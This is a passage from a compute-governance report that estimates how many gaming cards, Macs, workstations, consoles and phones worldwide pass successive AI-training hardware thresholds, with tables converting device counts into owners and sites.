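| Macs | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 15 | 0.9 | 22 | 77 | 124 | 124 |
| Ryzen AI Max and DGX Spark | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Other AI PCs | 0 | 0 | 18 | 45 | 0 | 2.7 | 23 | 81 | 81 |
| Workstations | 0.4 | 3.2 | 18 | 20 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 24 | 28 |

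At Step 3, the either-rule covers about 70 times as many machines as the both-rule, and at Step 4 about 32 times as many. For gaming cards, the ratio never exceeds 2.5. Macs account for most of the difference, including millions of thin laptops whose graphics processors are slower than a modern phone's.

Shipment figures since 2024 come mostly from market research. The figures for earlier shipments, lifespans, memory shares and the share of machines above each computing rate are assumptions. The low and high totals below are the sums of the low and high values for every class. This overstates the range a little, because the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. All figures are in millions.

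| Step | Both-rule: low | Central | High | Either-rule: low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 12 | 28 | 50 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 66 | 108 | 156 |
| 5 | 20 | 38 | 68 | 177 | 230 | 271 |
| 6 | 46 | 81 | 124 | 181 | 234 | 275 |

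## Counting game consoles and phones

By makers' ratings, about 1.1 billion phones and consoles met both the compute and memory thresholds for Step 6 on 30 June 2026, about five times the number of graphics cards, unified-memory computers and workstations that did. Owners could fine-tune a model with several billion parameters on perhaps 100 million of these phones and consoles. Most of the rest are phones that pass only because of a neural processor that training software rarely uses, or consoles that run only programs their makers have approved.

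### Console ratings

The rates below come from the makers' specifications. Where a maker publishes only a 32-bit rate for a recent AMD graphics processor, the table lists double that rate, because these processors do 16-bit arithmetic twice as fast. Nintendo publishes no rate, so the Switch 2 figure is an estimate based on the number and clock speed of its Nvidia graphics cores. For handheld gaming PCs, only half the memory is counted, as it was for AI PCs.

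| Device | Dense FP16 (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Highest Step, both-rule | Highest Step, either-rule | Sold by June 2026 (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 5 | 21 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 91 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro | at least 33 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Xbox Series X | 24 | 16 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| Xbox Series S | 8 | 10 | none | 5 | 20 |
| Switch 2 (docked) | 12 | 12 | 6 | 5 | 24 |
| Windows handheld | 17 | 16 (8 for graphics) | 6 | 5 | 4 |
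| Steam Deck | 3 | 16 (8 for graphics) | none | 5 | 5 |
| PlayStation 4 | 2 | 8 | none | 5 | 117 |
| Xbox One | 1 | 8 | none | 5 | 55 |
| Switch | under 1 | 4 | none | none | 156 |

The Switch 2 passes Step 6 only when docked to a television. In handheld mode it runs at a lower clock speed and reaches about 7 TFLOP/s, so a regulator would have to specify the mode. The PlayStation 4 and Xbox One were designed over a decade ago and are very slow, but their 8 GB of memory is enough to pass Steps 5 and 6 under the either-rule.

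### Consoles sold and still working

Sony Interactive Entertainment's *PlayStation Hardware* lists PlayStation 5 shipments by quarter, which add up to 95.3 million by the end of June 2026. Nintendo had sold 23.68 million Switch 2s by the same date, as Gematsu (2026) reports from the company's earnings release. The PlayStation 5 Pro's share of PlayStation 5 shipments is less certain. In *Circana*, gamedevreports writes that the Pro made up 13% of the PlayStation systems sold in the United States in 2025. Applying that share to the roughly 29 million consoles Sony shipped worldwide after the Pro's launch in November 2024 gives almost 4 million Pros.

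Microsoft no longer publishes Xbox sales, so outsiders estimate them, often from other companies' figures. AMD makes the main chips for the PlayStation 5, the Xbox Series consoles and the Steam Deck, and its total for this console generation passed 100 million in the last quarter of 2024. Wccftech's *Xbox Series S|X Have Sold Less Than 30 Million Units* (2025) reports that a leaker known as KeplerL2 subtracted the PlayStations and about 4 million Steam Decks from that total. This left at most 29 million Xboxes at the start of the quarter and at least 21 million at the end. On the forum of the sales tracker VGChartz, the user trunkswd took the tracker's estimate of 32 million Xboxes sold by the end of 2024 and added an assumed 1 million shipped but not yet sold. Those 33 million Xboxes and 75 million PlayStation 5s add up to 108 million consoles, which is consistent with AMD's total.

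Two other figures are near or above 30 million. Pure Xbox (2025) subtracts Sony's sales from a combined figure published by the games company Take-Two and gets just under 30 million for late 2024. VGChartz's total had reached 34.1 million by November 2025, according to Pure Xbox's *Latest Sales Estimates Suggest Xbox Sold Over Two Million Series X|S Consoles* (2025). Sales have since slowed. GameLuster's *S&P Kagan* gives shipments of 3.2 million for 2025 and fewer than 500,000 for the first quarter of 2026. Adding about 4 million for the 18 months to June 2026 raises the minimum from 21 million to 25 million. The count uses 33 million, with a range of 25 to 36 million.

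The split between the two Xbox models affects the count because only the Series X passes Step 6 under the both-rule. In the United States, 66% of the Xbox Series consoles sold in 2025 had no disc drive, according to gamedevreports. That group includes every Series S and some Series X consoles, so the Series S share for that market and year was at most 66%. The count uses an assumed Series S share of 60% for the whole generation.

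Handheld gaming PCs add little to the total. TechSpot's *Handheld gaming PCs surpass 6 million sales* cites an IDC estimate of about 6 million sold from 2022 to 2024, including 3.7 million Steam Decks. IDC expected just under 2 million more in 2025, while Omdia expected 2.3 million, according to Evertiq's *Omdia* (2025). DIGITIMES forecasts 1.7 million Windows handhelds for 2026. These figures imply that about 9 million had shipped by June 2026, nearly half of them with Windows.

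Consoles probably last longer than the 6 years assumed for graphics cards. With a mean life of 6 years, about 89 million PlayStation 5s and only 11 million PlayStation 4s would still work, a total of 100 million consoles for the 125 million people who use the PlayStation Network each month. A mean of 8 years gives 94 million and 38 million, a total of 132 million. Either total is possible, since family members share consoles and some working consoles stay switched off. The count uses a mean of 8 years in its central case, 6 in its low case and 10 in its high case, and it applies the PlayStation 4's survival rates to an assumed 55 million Xbox Ones.

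### Locked system software

A PlayStation 5 only runs programs that carry Sony's digital signature, so owners can't normally use it to train models. Its hardware would be capable of the work. At 30% utilization, it would fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens in about 22 hours, and the job would fit in its memory with QLoRA. Nintendo's consoles also block unsigned programs. Hobbyists have bypassed these restrictions on some consoles with old system software, but makers fix the flaws in updates, and few owners would know how to exploit them.

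Microsoft allows a little more. Its developer mode lets Xbox owners run home-made programs for a small fee, but a program gets only about 5 GB of memory. That is less than the 8 GB in Steps 5 and 6, though it could be enough for a small model.

Whether a console can be used as a general-purpose computer depends largely on its maker. Sony let PlayStation 3 owners install another operating system, such as Linux, from the console's launch in 2006, and researchers soon used it as a cheap computer. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory completed a cluster of about 1,700 PlayStation 3s, along with ordinary servers and graphics processors, to process radar images and other data. The cluster reached about 500 TFLOP/s, roughly half the rate of one H100.

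Sony had already dropped the feature from the slimmer model it launched in 2009. In April 2010 it released an update that removed the feature from existing consoles, citing security concerns. Owners who refused the update lost access to online play. The Air Force could keep its cluster running without updates, but any replacement had to be an older console that nobody had updated. Owners sued, and Sony later settled the case in the United States.

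A maker could also unlock its consoles with an update. If Sony did this for the PlayStation 5, more than 90 million locked consoles would become general-purpose computers within weeks. A count of usable consoles therefore depends on company policy as well as hardware.

### Phones in use

Makers have shipped about 1.2 billion smartphones a year since 2022. The count uses that round figure, with 1.3 billion for 2021 and 550 million for the first half of 2026. Assuming phones last 4 years on average, with a standard deviation of 1 year, there are about 4.7 billion working phones.

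The shares in the next table are judgements based on the memory that makers offer at different prices. Most cheap phones have 4 or 6 GB, while mid-range Android phones and recent iPhones usually have at least 8 GB. The share falls in 2026 because of the memory shortage. The last two columns count phones that also have a neural processor rated at at least 20 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

| Year of sale | Shipped (million) | Still working | Share with 8 GB | Working, with 8 GB (million) | Share with 8 GB and a fast neural processor | Working, with both (million) |
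|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1,300 | 16% | 25% | 52 | 0% | 0 |
| 2022 | 1,200 | 50% | 30% | 180 | 5% | 30 |
| 2023 | 1,200 | 84% | 40% | 403 | 10% | 101 |
| 2024 | 1,200 | 98% | 50% | 588 | 20% | 235 |
| 2025 | 1,200 | 100% | 55% | 660 | 35% | 420 |
| First half of 2026 | 550 | 100% | 50% | 275 | 40% | 220 |
| Total | 6,650 | | | 2,158 | | 1,006 |

Lowering every memory share by about 10 percentage points would reduce the 8 GB total to about 1.6 billion. Increasing the shares by the same amount and assuming a mean life of 5 years would raise it to about 3 billion. For phones with a fast neural processor, the range is 0.6 to 1.4 billion.

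### Converting a neural processor's rating

Makers rate neural processors in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), usually for 8-bit arithmetic. If the processor can also do 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed, a rating of 35 TOPS converts to 17.5 TFLOP/s. A 4-bit rating has to be divided by four instead of two, and any rating that relies on sparsity has to be halved again. With the 8-bit conversion, Step 6 corresponds to 20 dense TOPS, Step 5 to 60 and Step 4 to 200.

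Makers do not always state the precision at which they rate a chip's speed. Apple rated the neural processor in its A16 phone chip at 17 TOPS and the one in the next chip, the A17 Pro, at 35. Much of that increase probably reflects a change from 16-bit to 8-bit ratings. If so, the two processors have nearly the same 16-bit speed, and many older iPhones also meet the rate figure in Step 6. The count leaves out these older phones, which have only 4 or 6 GB of memory.

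Dividing by two also assumes that the 16-bit mode exists and is half as fast. Some neural processors handle only whole numbers, and on others the 16-bit mode is much slower than that. Training with whole numbers alone is difficult because gradients are often too small to represent on such a coarse scale.

Software is another obstacle. Makers design neural processors to run finished models, and the programming tools for these processors often provide no way to compute the gradients needed for training. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, examined the source code of eleven software packages for running or training models, many of them for phones. Six could not compute gradients through a compressed model at all. Three could do so only after decompressing the weights, which takes more time and memory.

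The difficulty comes from how the packages store a compressed model. Each group of 64 neighbouring weights shares one scale factor. The forward calculation reads along a group, so it can add up 64 products and apply the scale once. The backward calculation reads across the groups, where the scale changes at every step, so it needs its own routine. MLX, Apple's package, contained a fast one, but the rest of the package never called it, and it gave wrong results. Geyko and colleagues repaired it, which cut a complete training run on an iPhone from 2.55 to 1.74 hours. Software can therefore increase the training capacity of phones that people already own, an increase that sales figures would not show.

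If neural processors are not counted, almost no phone could pass Step 6 under the both-rule. The best candidates are the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, whose graphics cores include matrix units like those in Apple's M5. Scaling the M5's 17 TFLOP/s by the number of cores gives about 10 TFLOP/s for these phones. The count of AI PCs also left out neural processors. Including them would raise that count too, because Microsoft requires 40 TOPS for a Copilot-certified PC.

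### Fine-tuning on a phone

Geyko and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on the graphics processor of an iPhone 17 Pro. They used LoRA on a 4-bit model and recomputed activations. They wanted to adapt the model to one person's product reviews without sending the reviews to a server. In a similar test with film descriptions, models trained on the phone did about as well as those trained on a server.

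The phone has 12 GB of memory, but the operating system stopped any app that used more than about 6 GB. That limit is about twelve times the 512 MB that *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* gives as typical for an app, but Geyko and colleagues needed special permission from Apple to exceed the normal limit. Training took 4.1 GB with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model fitted only with texts of up to 256 tokens, and needed 5.6 GB.

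Heat cut the phone's training speed by about half, from 166 tokens a second when cold to between 83 and 89 when hot, and half of that loss came within about six minutes. Geyko and colleagues tried pausing after every step and resting for two minutes in every twelve. The phone cooled, but every schedule with pauses completed less work per hour than continuous training. At 6 operations per parameter per token, 85 tokens a second is about 1.5 TFLOP/s, or 15% of the graphics processor's estimated peak and 9% of the neural processor's converted rating.

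The shortest complete run on mains power covered 405 reviews, or 0.64 million tokens over three passes, and took 1.9 hours. On battery, the same run used 47% of a full charge. The longest run covered 987 reviews and took 7.2 hours on mains power. On battery, it drained a full charge a little over halfway through. The app also had to stay open with the screen on, because iOS did not let background programs use the graphics processor.

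Android experiments have used smaller models. In *MobileFineTuner*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1 billion parameters on an iQOO 15, a high-end phone. Training the largest on a set of school-level science questions took 35.5 hours and 8.9 GB of memory. On two older Huawei phones with 8 GB, several models ran out of memory until the researchers turned on memory-saving measures, such as moving idle parameters to storage. All four models they tried on these phones, the largest with about half a billion parameters, could then finish training.

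These results can be scaled to the earlier example of fine-tuning on ten million tokens. Geng and colleagues processed at most 1,024 tokens per step, so the scaled times are minimums.

| Phone | Model size (parameters) | Measured speed | Time for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 Pro | 3 billion | 0.011 seconds per token | 31 hours |
| iQOO phone | 0.5 billion | 107 seconds per step | 12 days or more |
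| Huawei Nova 9 Pro | 0.5 billion | 4.9 minutes per step | 33 days or more |

The iPhone was over nine times as fast as the iQOO phone while running a model six times as large. Both are recent high-end phones, so the gap probably has more to do with the software, and whether it uses the matrix units, than with the chips. If time grows in proportion to model size, the iPhone would need about 3.5 days for an 8-billion-parameter model, as long as no text exceeded 256 tokens. That is about twice the 44 hours calculated for a device exactly at the Step 6 rate.

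Less memory may be enough if the owner accepts slower training. *Memory-Efficient Backpropagation for Fine-Tuning LLMs on Resource-Constrained Mobile Devices* (Song and Tang, 2025) reports fine-tuning models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on an iPhone 15 Pro Max in under 1 GB. Geyko and colleagues point out that this work measured single training steps on the phone, not complete runs, so it shows that training fits in memory but not how a hot phone would perform over hours of it. *MobiLLM* (2025) adds that a phone can give only a fraction of its memory to training without disturbing its user, though this matters little if the owner leaves it charging overnight.

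### Rated and usable devices

A device counts as rated if its specifications pass the Step. It counts as usable if it also lets an ordinary owner fine-tune a model with at least 3 billion parameters within days. No locked console counts as usable, but handheld gaming PCs do because their owners can install any software.

The central count of usable phones includes only iPhones with 12 GB of memory, the only phones with a published example of a complete training run of that size. Apple does not publish unit sales, so the count assumes 100 million of these phones, about half of all iPhones sold between September 2025 and June 2026. A strict reading of "ordinary owner" would reduce the count to zero, because the software is research code that the owner has to build into an app. Including every iPhone with at least 8 GB, based on Song and Tang's result, would raise the count to about 450 million.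 If the model had half a billion parameters, most of the 2.2 billion phones with 8 GB might qualify, but many would take weeks to train it.

A legal definition based on hardware would capture the rated devices. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts neural processors as AI chips, and an 8-bit processor rated at 35 TOPS scores 280 in TPP, the export-control unit, even if it can't do 16-bit arithmetic. That is above the 160 that corresponds to Step 6. Consoles are less clear, because the draft does not specify whether the owner or the maker must be able to repurpose hardware designed for other uses. Excluding locked consoles would remove about 130 million machines from Step 6 under the both-rule, but regulators would have to watch for every broken lock and every change in a maker's policy.

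Sets of these devices can also cross the draft's 1,280 GB memory limit, as the film studio's desktops did. If shared memory counts, 81 PlayStation 5s in a warehouse exceed it, and so do 161 phones with 8 GB each in a school. The longest iPhone training run used about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 1/240,000 of the amount at which the draft's monitoring begins.

The tables count working devices in millions. Console and handheld sales since 2020 come from company reports and outside estimates, while lifespans, phone shares and the number of usable phones are assumptions. The Step 5 figure for phones under the both-rule is little more than a guess about the newest Android chips. The figures for phones with 16 or 24 GB of memory are also little more than guesses. The low case for consoles at Step 6 excludes the Switch 2.

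| Both-rule | Low | Central | High | Usable (central) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 2 to 4, consoles and phones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 5, consoles and handhelds | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Step 5, phones | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| Step 6, consoles and handhelds | 99 | 134 | 141 | 4 |
| Step 6, phones | 600 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 100 |

| Either-rule | Low | Central | High | Usable (central) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
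| Step 2, consoles and phones | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3, consoles and handhelds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3, phones | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Step 4, consoles and handhelds | 96 | 106 | 112 | 0 |
| Step 4, phones | 40 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Steps 5 and 6, consoles and handhelds | 160 | 214 | 265 | 9 |
| Steps 5 and 6, phones | 1,600 | 2,200 | 3,000 | 100 |

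## From devices to owners and sites

A person with a gaming PC, a MacBook and a PlayStation 5 can appear three times in the device totals, under "Counting gaming graphics cards", "Counting unified-memory computers and workstations" and "Counting game consoles and phones". A regulator would deal with one owner, usually at one address. On plausible assumptions, 10 million devices belong to about 6.5 million owners at 6 million addresses. Organizations hold a fifth of those devices but make up less than 2% of the owners.

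### How far the classes overlap

The number of distinct owners always lies between two limits:

**owners in the largest class ≤ distinct owners ≤ sum of the owners in every class**

The lower limit applies if everyone in the smaller classes also owns a device in the largest one, and the upper limit applies if nobody owns devices in more than one class. Both limits are numbers of owners, so a person with two graphics cards should count only once in that class. The examples here assume one device per owner in each class.

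At Step 6 under the both-rule, phones far outnumber all other devices, so the limits on the number of owners are fairly close, at 1.0 and 1.36 billion. At Step 4 under the either-rule, the limits are proportionally much further apart, at 108 and 375 million, because graphics cards, computers, consoles and phones each contribute between 61 and 108 million devices.

Household surveys can lower the upper limit. Destatis, Germany's statistical office, finds a smartphone in 88.1% of households and a laptop in 75.5%. These shares add up to 163.6%, so at least 63.6% of households have both, and between 88.1% and 100% have at least one. The number of distinct households is therefore 54% to 61% of the sum. Only 11.9% of households lack a smartphone, so adding laptops and consoles to a rule that already covers every smartphone would bring in at most 13.5% more households, however common consoles are.

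This works only when the shares are large, and the German figures include many phones and laptops too weak for any Step, so Step 4 needs a rough calculation instead. Suppose the owners come from 1.2 billion households, about half the world's total, and owning one kind of device does not affect the chance of owning another. Cards would be in 5.1% of these households, computers in 9.0%, consoles in 8.8% and phones in 8.3%. The share with none of the four would be 0.949 × 0.910 × 0.912 × 0.917, or 72%, so 334 million households would have at least one.

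That is only 11% below the simple sum. The true figure is probably lower, because people who spend a lot on a graphics card are more likely than average to have a recent console or an expensive phone. A reasonable guess is 200 to 300 million. A survey that asked for model names across all four classes would provide a measured figure. Ofcom's *Technology Tracker 2024 data tables* already include a question on which consoles UK households with a console actively use.

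### Organizations as owners

Organizations need to be treated separately because one can own hundreds of devices. Counts exist for some kinds of organization but rarely for the devices they own. The numbers below are rough.

| Kind of organization | Number | Devices likely to pass a Step |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with workstations | No count | Professional cards, mostly a few per office |
| Universities and colleges | About 20,000 worldwide | Workstations and servers with several cards |
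| Schools | About 1.5 million in India, 130,000 in the United States | Laptops and AI PCs |
| Internet cafés | Around 100,000 in China in 2020 | Gaming cards, often 50 to 200 per café |

The count of firms has to start from the number of machines. About 3.2 million workstations meet both figures in Step 4. If the firms that own these workstations have ten each on average, there are about 320,000 such firms. Many firms lease their computers, so the legal owner may be the leasing company rather than the firm that uses them. A university may be a single legal owner even though dozens of its departments buy equipment independently.

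Cryptocurrency miners once owned gaming cards in bulk. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) attributes about a third of the data-centre industry's electricity use in 2021, or 15 GW, to mining. Bitcoin probably accounted for two thirds of that, and its miners use specialised chips that cannot train AI models. Most of the rest went to Ethereum, which people mined mainly with graphics cards. At 250 W per card, including a share of the host computer, the remaining 5 GW could power 20 million cards, or one for every eight boards shipped from 2019 to 2022. Since some Ethereum miners also used specialised machines, 20 million is closer to a maximum than a central estimate.

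Ethereum stopped using miners in September 2022, and many miners sold their graphics cards. Lists of today's mining sites do not show where those cards went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 US government count of 137 mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Because the count came after Ethereum stopped using miners and the sites average 75 MW, nearly all of them must be Bitcoin mines.

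### What records show after a resale

A sales record identifies the first buyer at best. If a fifth of graphics cards change hands each year, 51% are still with their first buyer after three years and 33% after five. The one-fifth rate is an assumption, because there is no central record of private sales.

Resale across borders distorts national counts more than the world total. A used card that goes from Germany to Nigeria remains in German sales figures and never enters Nigerian ones. These two errors cancel in a world count but not in each country's own register. Customs data can't reliably correct them because the codes group graphics cards with other computer parts. Large numbers of devices can also move quickly. Pilz and Heim report that China had as much as 75% of the world's mining capacity before it banned mining in 2021, and that mining then grew in places with cheap energy, such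 as Kazakhstan. Much of the equipment probably moved too.

Sellers and makers know more about some classes than others.

| Device | Identifier | Who can link it to a person | Where the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card | Serial number on the board, another identifier in the chip | Online shops, or the maker if the buyer registers the warranty | Cash sales, resale, cards sold inside a finished PC |
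| Mac | Serial number | Apple, through the user's account | Macs used without an account |
| Workstation | Serial number | The maker, through a service contract | Leasing, disposal at the end of the contract |
| Console | Serial number | The console maker, through the player's account | Consoles that never go online |
| Phone | Serial number, and a number that mobile networks read | Network operators and account providers | Prepaid cards bought without identification |

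Account records are more useful than sales records because they usually still identify a device's user after it changes hands. Makers can link most consoles and phones to an active account, but regulators have less need to trace these than graphics cards, which are much better suited to training and have the weakest records. Steam's survey can't fill that gap because Valve publishes only overall shares.

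The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require governments to submit a register of large sets of chips every 90 days, listing the chips' type, quantity and location, and their serial numbers where available. Governments would also have to give 14 days' notice of any transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction. A similar rule for single gaming cards would add about 58 million failed cards to the register, the difference between the number shipped since 2019 and the number still working.

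For chips outside these sets, the draft calls only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, which Scher and colleagues interpret as monitoring sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Three RTX 4090s have a combined rate of 990 TFLOP/s, 1 TFLOP/s more than an H100, so three is the smallest sale that would qualify. A buyer could therefore collect 48 cards in 24 unmonitored purchases of two. Scher and colleagues considered registering every loose chip but decided against it, partly because they expect few H100-class chips to remain unaccounted for. That expectation does not cover the roughly 3 million gaming cards that pass Step 3.

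### From data centres to households

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI traced most frontier AI chips to an owning company, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that its catalogue of identified facilities covered only 15% of all such chips. Ownership may be a better guide to location for consumer devices, because private owners usually keep them at home.

The largest sites are data centres. Pilz and Heim estimate that in 2023 between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres had a capacity above 0.1 MW, including between 335 and 1,325 above 10 MW. Both ranges are 70% confidence intervals. They also estimate that about 140 were above 100 MW, by adding up the locations that big technology companies report and allowing for China and smaller firms. They checked this figure against electricity use. Data centres used about 45 GW in total, and those above 100 MW probably used no more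 than half of it. If each of these had a capacity of 200 MW and ran at half load, there could be at most 225 of them.

The lower end is less certain because companies rarely report their own server rooms. Pilz and Heim compare three outside sources, which imply totals of just under 5,000, about 5,500 and about 21,000. They expect such figures to miss many small company sites and many sites in China. The term "data centre" is also vague, since people use it even for one room with a dozen servers in an office building.

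Newer counts use other definitions. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that hyperscale operators, the companies with the biggest cloud and internet services, had 1,360 large data centres at the end of 2025 and nearly 800 more planned. The existing total is slightly above the top of Pilz and Heim's range for 10 MW, although Synergy classifies sites by operator and not by power. In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) used public evidence to list 9,946 data centres of every kind, counting a campus with several buildings once. They screened 451 candidates for direct evidence of AI use and found it at 181. They treat all data centres without such evidence as unresolved, so the number of AI sites could be anywhere from 181 to 9,946.

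One data centre can also house hardware belonging to many owners. Pilz and Heim estimate that 30% to 50% of all data-centre hardware is in shared buildings, where a landlord supplies power and cooling and the tenants install their own machines. Even hyperscale operators lease over 40% of their capacity, according to Synergy Research Group.

At the lowest thresholds, sites are homes and ordinary workplaces. With 8.2 billion people and an average of 3.5 per household, the world has about 2.3 billion households. Nobody counts business premises worldwide, but the United States has about 8 million workplaces with employees. Scaling that up by population gives 190 million for the world, while scaling by economic output gives about 32 million. Some addresses are counted as both households and workplaces, because many small businesses operate from someone's home.

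The two ends differ by a factor of more than a million, but they measure different things. The data-centre figures classify buildings by electric power, and most of the machines in them run websites, store data or do other work without AI chips. The household figure includes homes with no computer. Neither is a count of sites above a Step. Even the 0.1 MW category begins well above Step 1, because that much power can run 80 to 100 H100s, five or six times the limit of 16.

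### Ten million devices as owners and addresses

The conversion needs two ratios:

**owners = devices ÷ devices per owner**

**sites = owners ÷ owners per address**

This example converts 10 million devices, a number between the central counts of gaming cards at Steps 3 and 4 under the both-rule, into owners and sites, counted as addresses. It assumes that individuals own 80% of the devices, with 1.25 devices per owner and 1.1 owners per address. Those 8 million devices then belong to 6.4 million people at 5.8 million addresses. Organizations own the other 2 million. Assuming 20 devices and 1.5 addresses per organization, there are 100,000 organizations at 150,000 addresses. The total is 6.5 million owners and 6.0 million sites.

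All the inputs are assumptions. The table shows how much the result changes with more and less concentrated ownership.

| | More concentrated | Central | Less concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of devices in private hands | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Devices per private owner | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
| Private owners per address | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.02 |
| Devices per organization | 50 | 20 | 5 |
| Addresses per organization | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
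| Private owners (million) | 3.75 | 6.40 | 8.57 |
| Organizations (million) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| **All owners (million)** | **3.8** | **6.5** | **8.8** |
| **All sites (million)** | **3.2** | **6.0** | **8.7** |

Across quite different inputs, the number of sites stays between about a third and nine tenths of the number of devices. The number of devices is often more uncertain than this ratio, particularly for machines with a lot of memory.

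Phones need different ratios. Destatis' *Ausstattung privater Haushalte mit Informations- und Kommunikationstechnik* (2022) gives 164.7 smartphones per 100 households. If that figure and the 88.1% ownership share describe roughly the same year, a German household with any smartphone has 1.87 on average. Most people use one phone, so 10 million phones mean nearly 10 million owners but perhaps only 5.3 million addresses. If only some of a household's phones pass the Step, the same 10 million are spread over more addresses. Larger households elsewhere in the world would mean fewer addresses.

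Averages also hide how unevenly devices are spread across organizations. An average of 20 across 100,000 organizations could mean that each has about 20, or that 99,000 have 10 each and the other 1,000 have 1,010 each. A limit on large sets of devices would apply to no organizations in the first case and to 1,000 in the second.

### Who holds enough cards to reach Step 1

Step 1 applies to such sets, and exceeding either of its figures is enough under the draft treaty. At 330 TFLOP/s each, 48 RTX 4090s exceed the computing rate. The earlier figure of 49 came from a slightly lower rate per card. For most other models, a growing collection exceeds the memory figure first.

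| Device | Number to exceed the computing rate | Number to exceed the memory |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 38 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 48 | 54 |
| RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 112 | 54 |
| RTX 5070 (12 GB) | 128 | 107 |
| RTX 3060 (12 GB) | 311 | 107 |
| RTX 4060 (8 GB) | 260 | 161 |
| RTX PRO 6000 (96 GB) | 32 | 14 |
| MacBook Air, M4 (16 GB) | 3,957 | 81 |

Gaming cards are a much cheaper way to reach the limit than the $500,000 set of H100s that Scher and colleagues had in mind. At the price of $3,699 each that PCWorld found in March 2026, 38 RTX 5090s cost about $141,000, not including the computers to hold them. Electricity is a more practical obstacle for a private owner. Forty-eight RTX 4090s draw up to 21.6 kW, as much as seven electric ovens, and turn all of it into heat.

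Private owners are therefore likely to be former miners, who already have the wiring and ventilation. A typical mining rig holds 6 to 12 cards, so 48 cards fill four to eight rigs. Most old mining cards are slower than an RTX 4090, but 54 RTX 3090s are enough to exceed the memory limit.

The organizations most likely to have a set of fast cards are animation studios, university laboratories, companies that rent out computing time on gaming cards, and the Chinese workshops that rebuild cards for servers. Six servers with eight RTX 4090s each, or 48 cards, are enough. About 2.9 million gaming cards pass Step 3, so there can be at most about 60,000 sets of 48, even if every card is in one. If a tenth of the cards are in such sets, there are about 6,000 sets, or fewer if the sets are larger.

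Sets that exceed only the memory limit are probably more common, and many have nothing to do with AI. An internet café with 107 RTX 3060s exceeds it. So does a shop or warehouse with the same number of new 12 GB cards in their boxes, because the draft's definition does not require the chips to be in use. If unified memory counts, 81 basic MacBooks in an office are enough too. The United States has nearly 200,000 workplaces with at least 100 employees. If one in twenty gave every employee a Mac with 16 GB, there would be about 10,000 covered clusters in these workplaces.

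The definition also doesn't require a set to have one owner. Tenants in a large apartment building could form a set without knowing one another, because their devices are in the same place. Forty-eight volunteers at different addresses, each lending their own RTX 4090 to a shared training project over the internet, could also form a set. A regulator could not find the volunteers' set by looking for a buyer of many cards or a building with unusual electricity use, and would have to know about the project.

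## How the count grows as the threshold falls

About 3.3 million devices met both the compute and memory thresholds in Step 3 on 30 June 2026. The number was 28 million at Step 4, 214 million at Step 5 and 1.4 billion at Step 6. The count grows six- to ninefold each time the compute threshold falls by about a factor of three. A threshold meant to track a fixed AI capability may have to fall by that factor every year, because better algorithms and data keep reducing the computation the capability requires.

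### Devices, owners and sites

The device figures in the table are sums of the class totals for gaming cards, unified-memory computers, workstations, consoles and phones. For each Step, the low figure is the sum of the low totals, and the high figure is the sum of the high totals.

Most of the owner and site figures use the central ratios from the earlier example of ten million devices, 0.65 owners and 0.60 addresses per device. Phones dominate at Step 6 under the both-rule and at Steps 5 and 6 under the either-rule, so the table uses one owner per phone and the German figure of 0.53 addresses per phone there. At those Steps, half the owners of other devices are also assumed to have a phone that passes, so they add no new owner or address.

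All figures are in millions, with the low and high values in brackets. The ranges for owners and sites reflect only the uncertainty in the number of devices.

| Rule and Step | Devices | Owners | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-rule, Step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both-rule, Step 3 | 3.3 (1.7–5.4) | 2.1 (1.1–3.5) | 2.0 (1.0–3.2) |
| Both-rule, Step 4 | 28 (14–47) | 18 (9–30) | 17 (8–28) |
| Both-rule, Step 5 | 214 (93–400) | 139 (60–260) | 128 (56–240) |
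| Both-rule, Step 6 | 1,360 (820–1,900) | 1,120 (670–1,560) | 640 (380–890) |
| Either-rule, Step 2 | 1.6 (0.6–4.4) | 1.0 (0.4–2.9) | 1.0 (0.4–2.6) |
| Either-rule, Step 3 | 34 (15–61) | 22 (9–40) | 20 (9–37) |
| Either-rule, Step 4 | 375 (233–566) | 244 (151–368) | 225 (140–340) |
| Either-rule, Step 5 | 2,820 (2,020–3,810) | 2,400 (1,740–3,260) | 1,350 (980–1,830) |
| Either-rule, Step 6 | 2,830 (2,030–3,840) | 2,410 (1,740–3,270) | 1,360 (980–1,840) |

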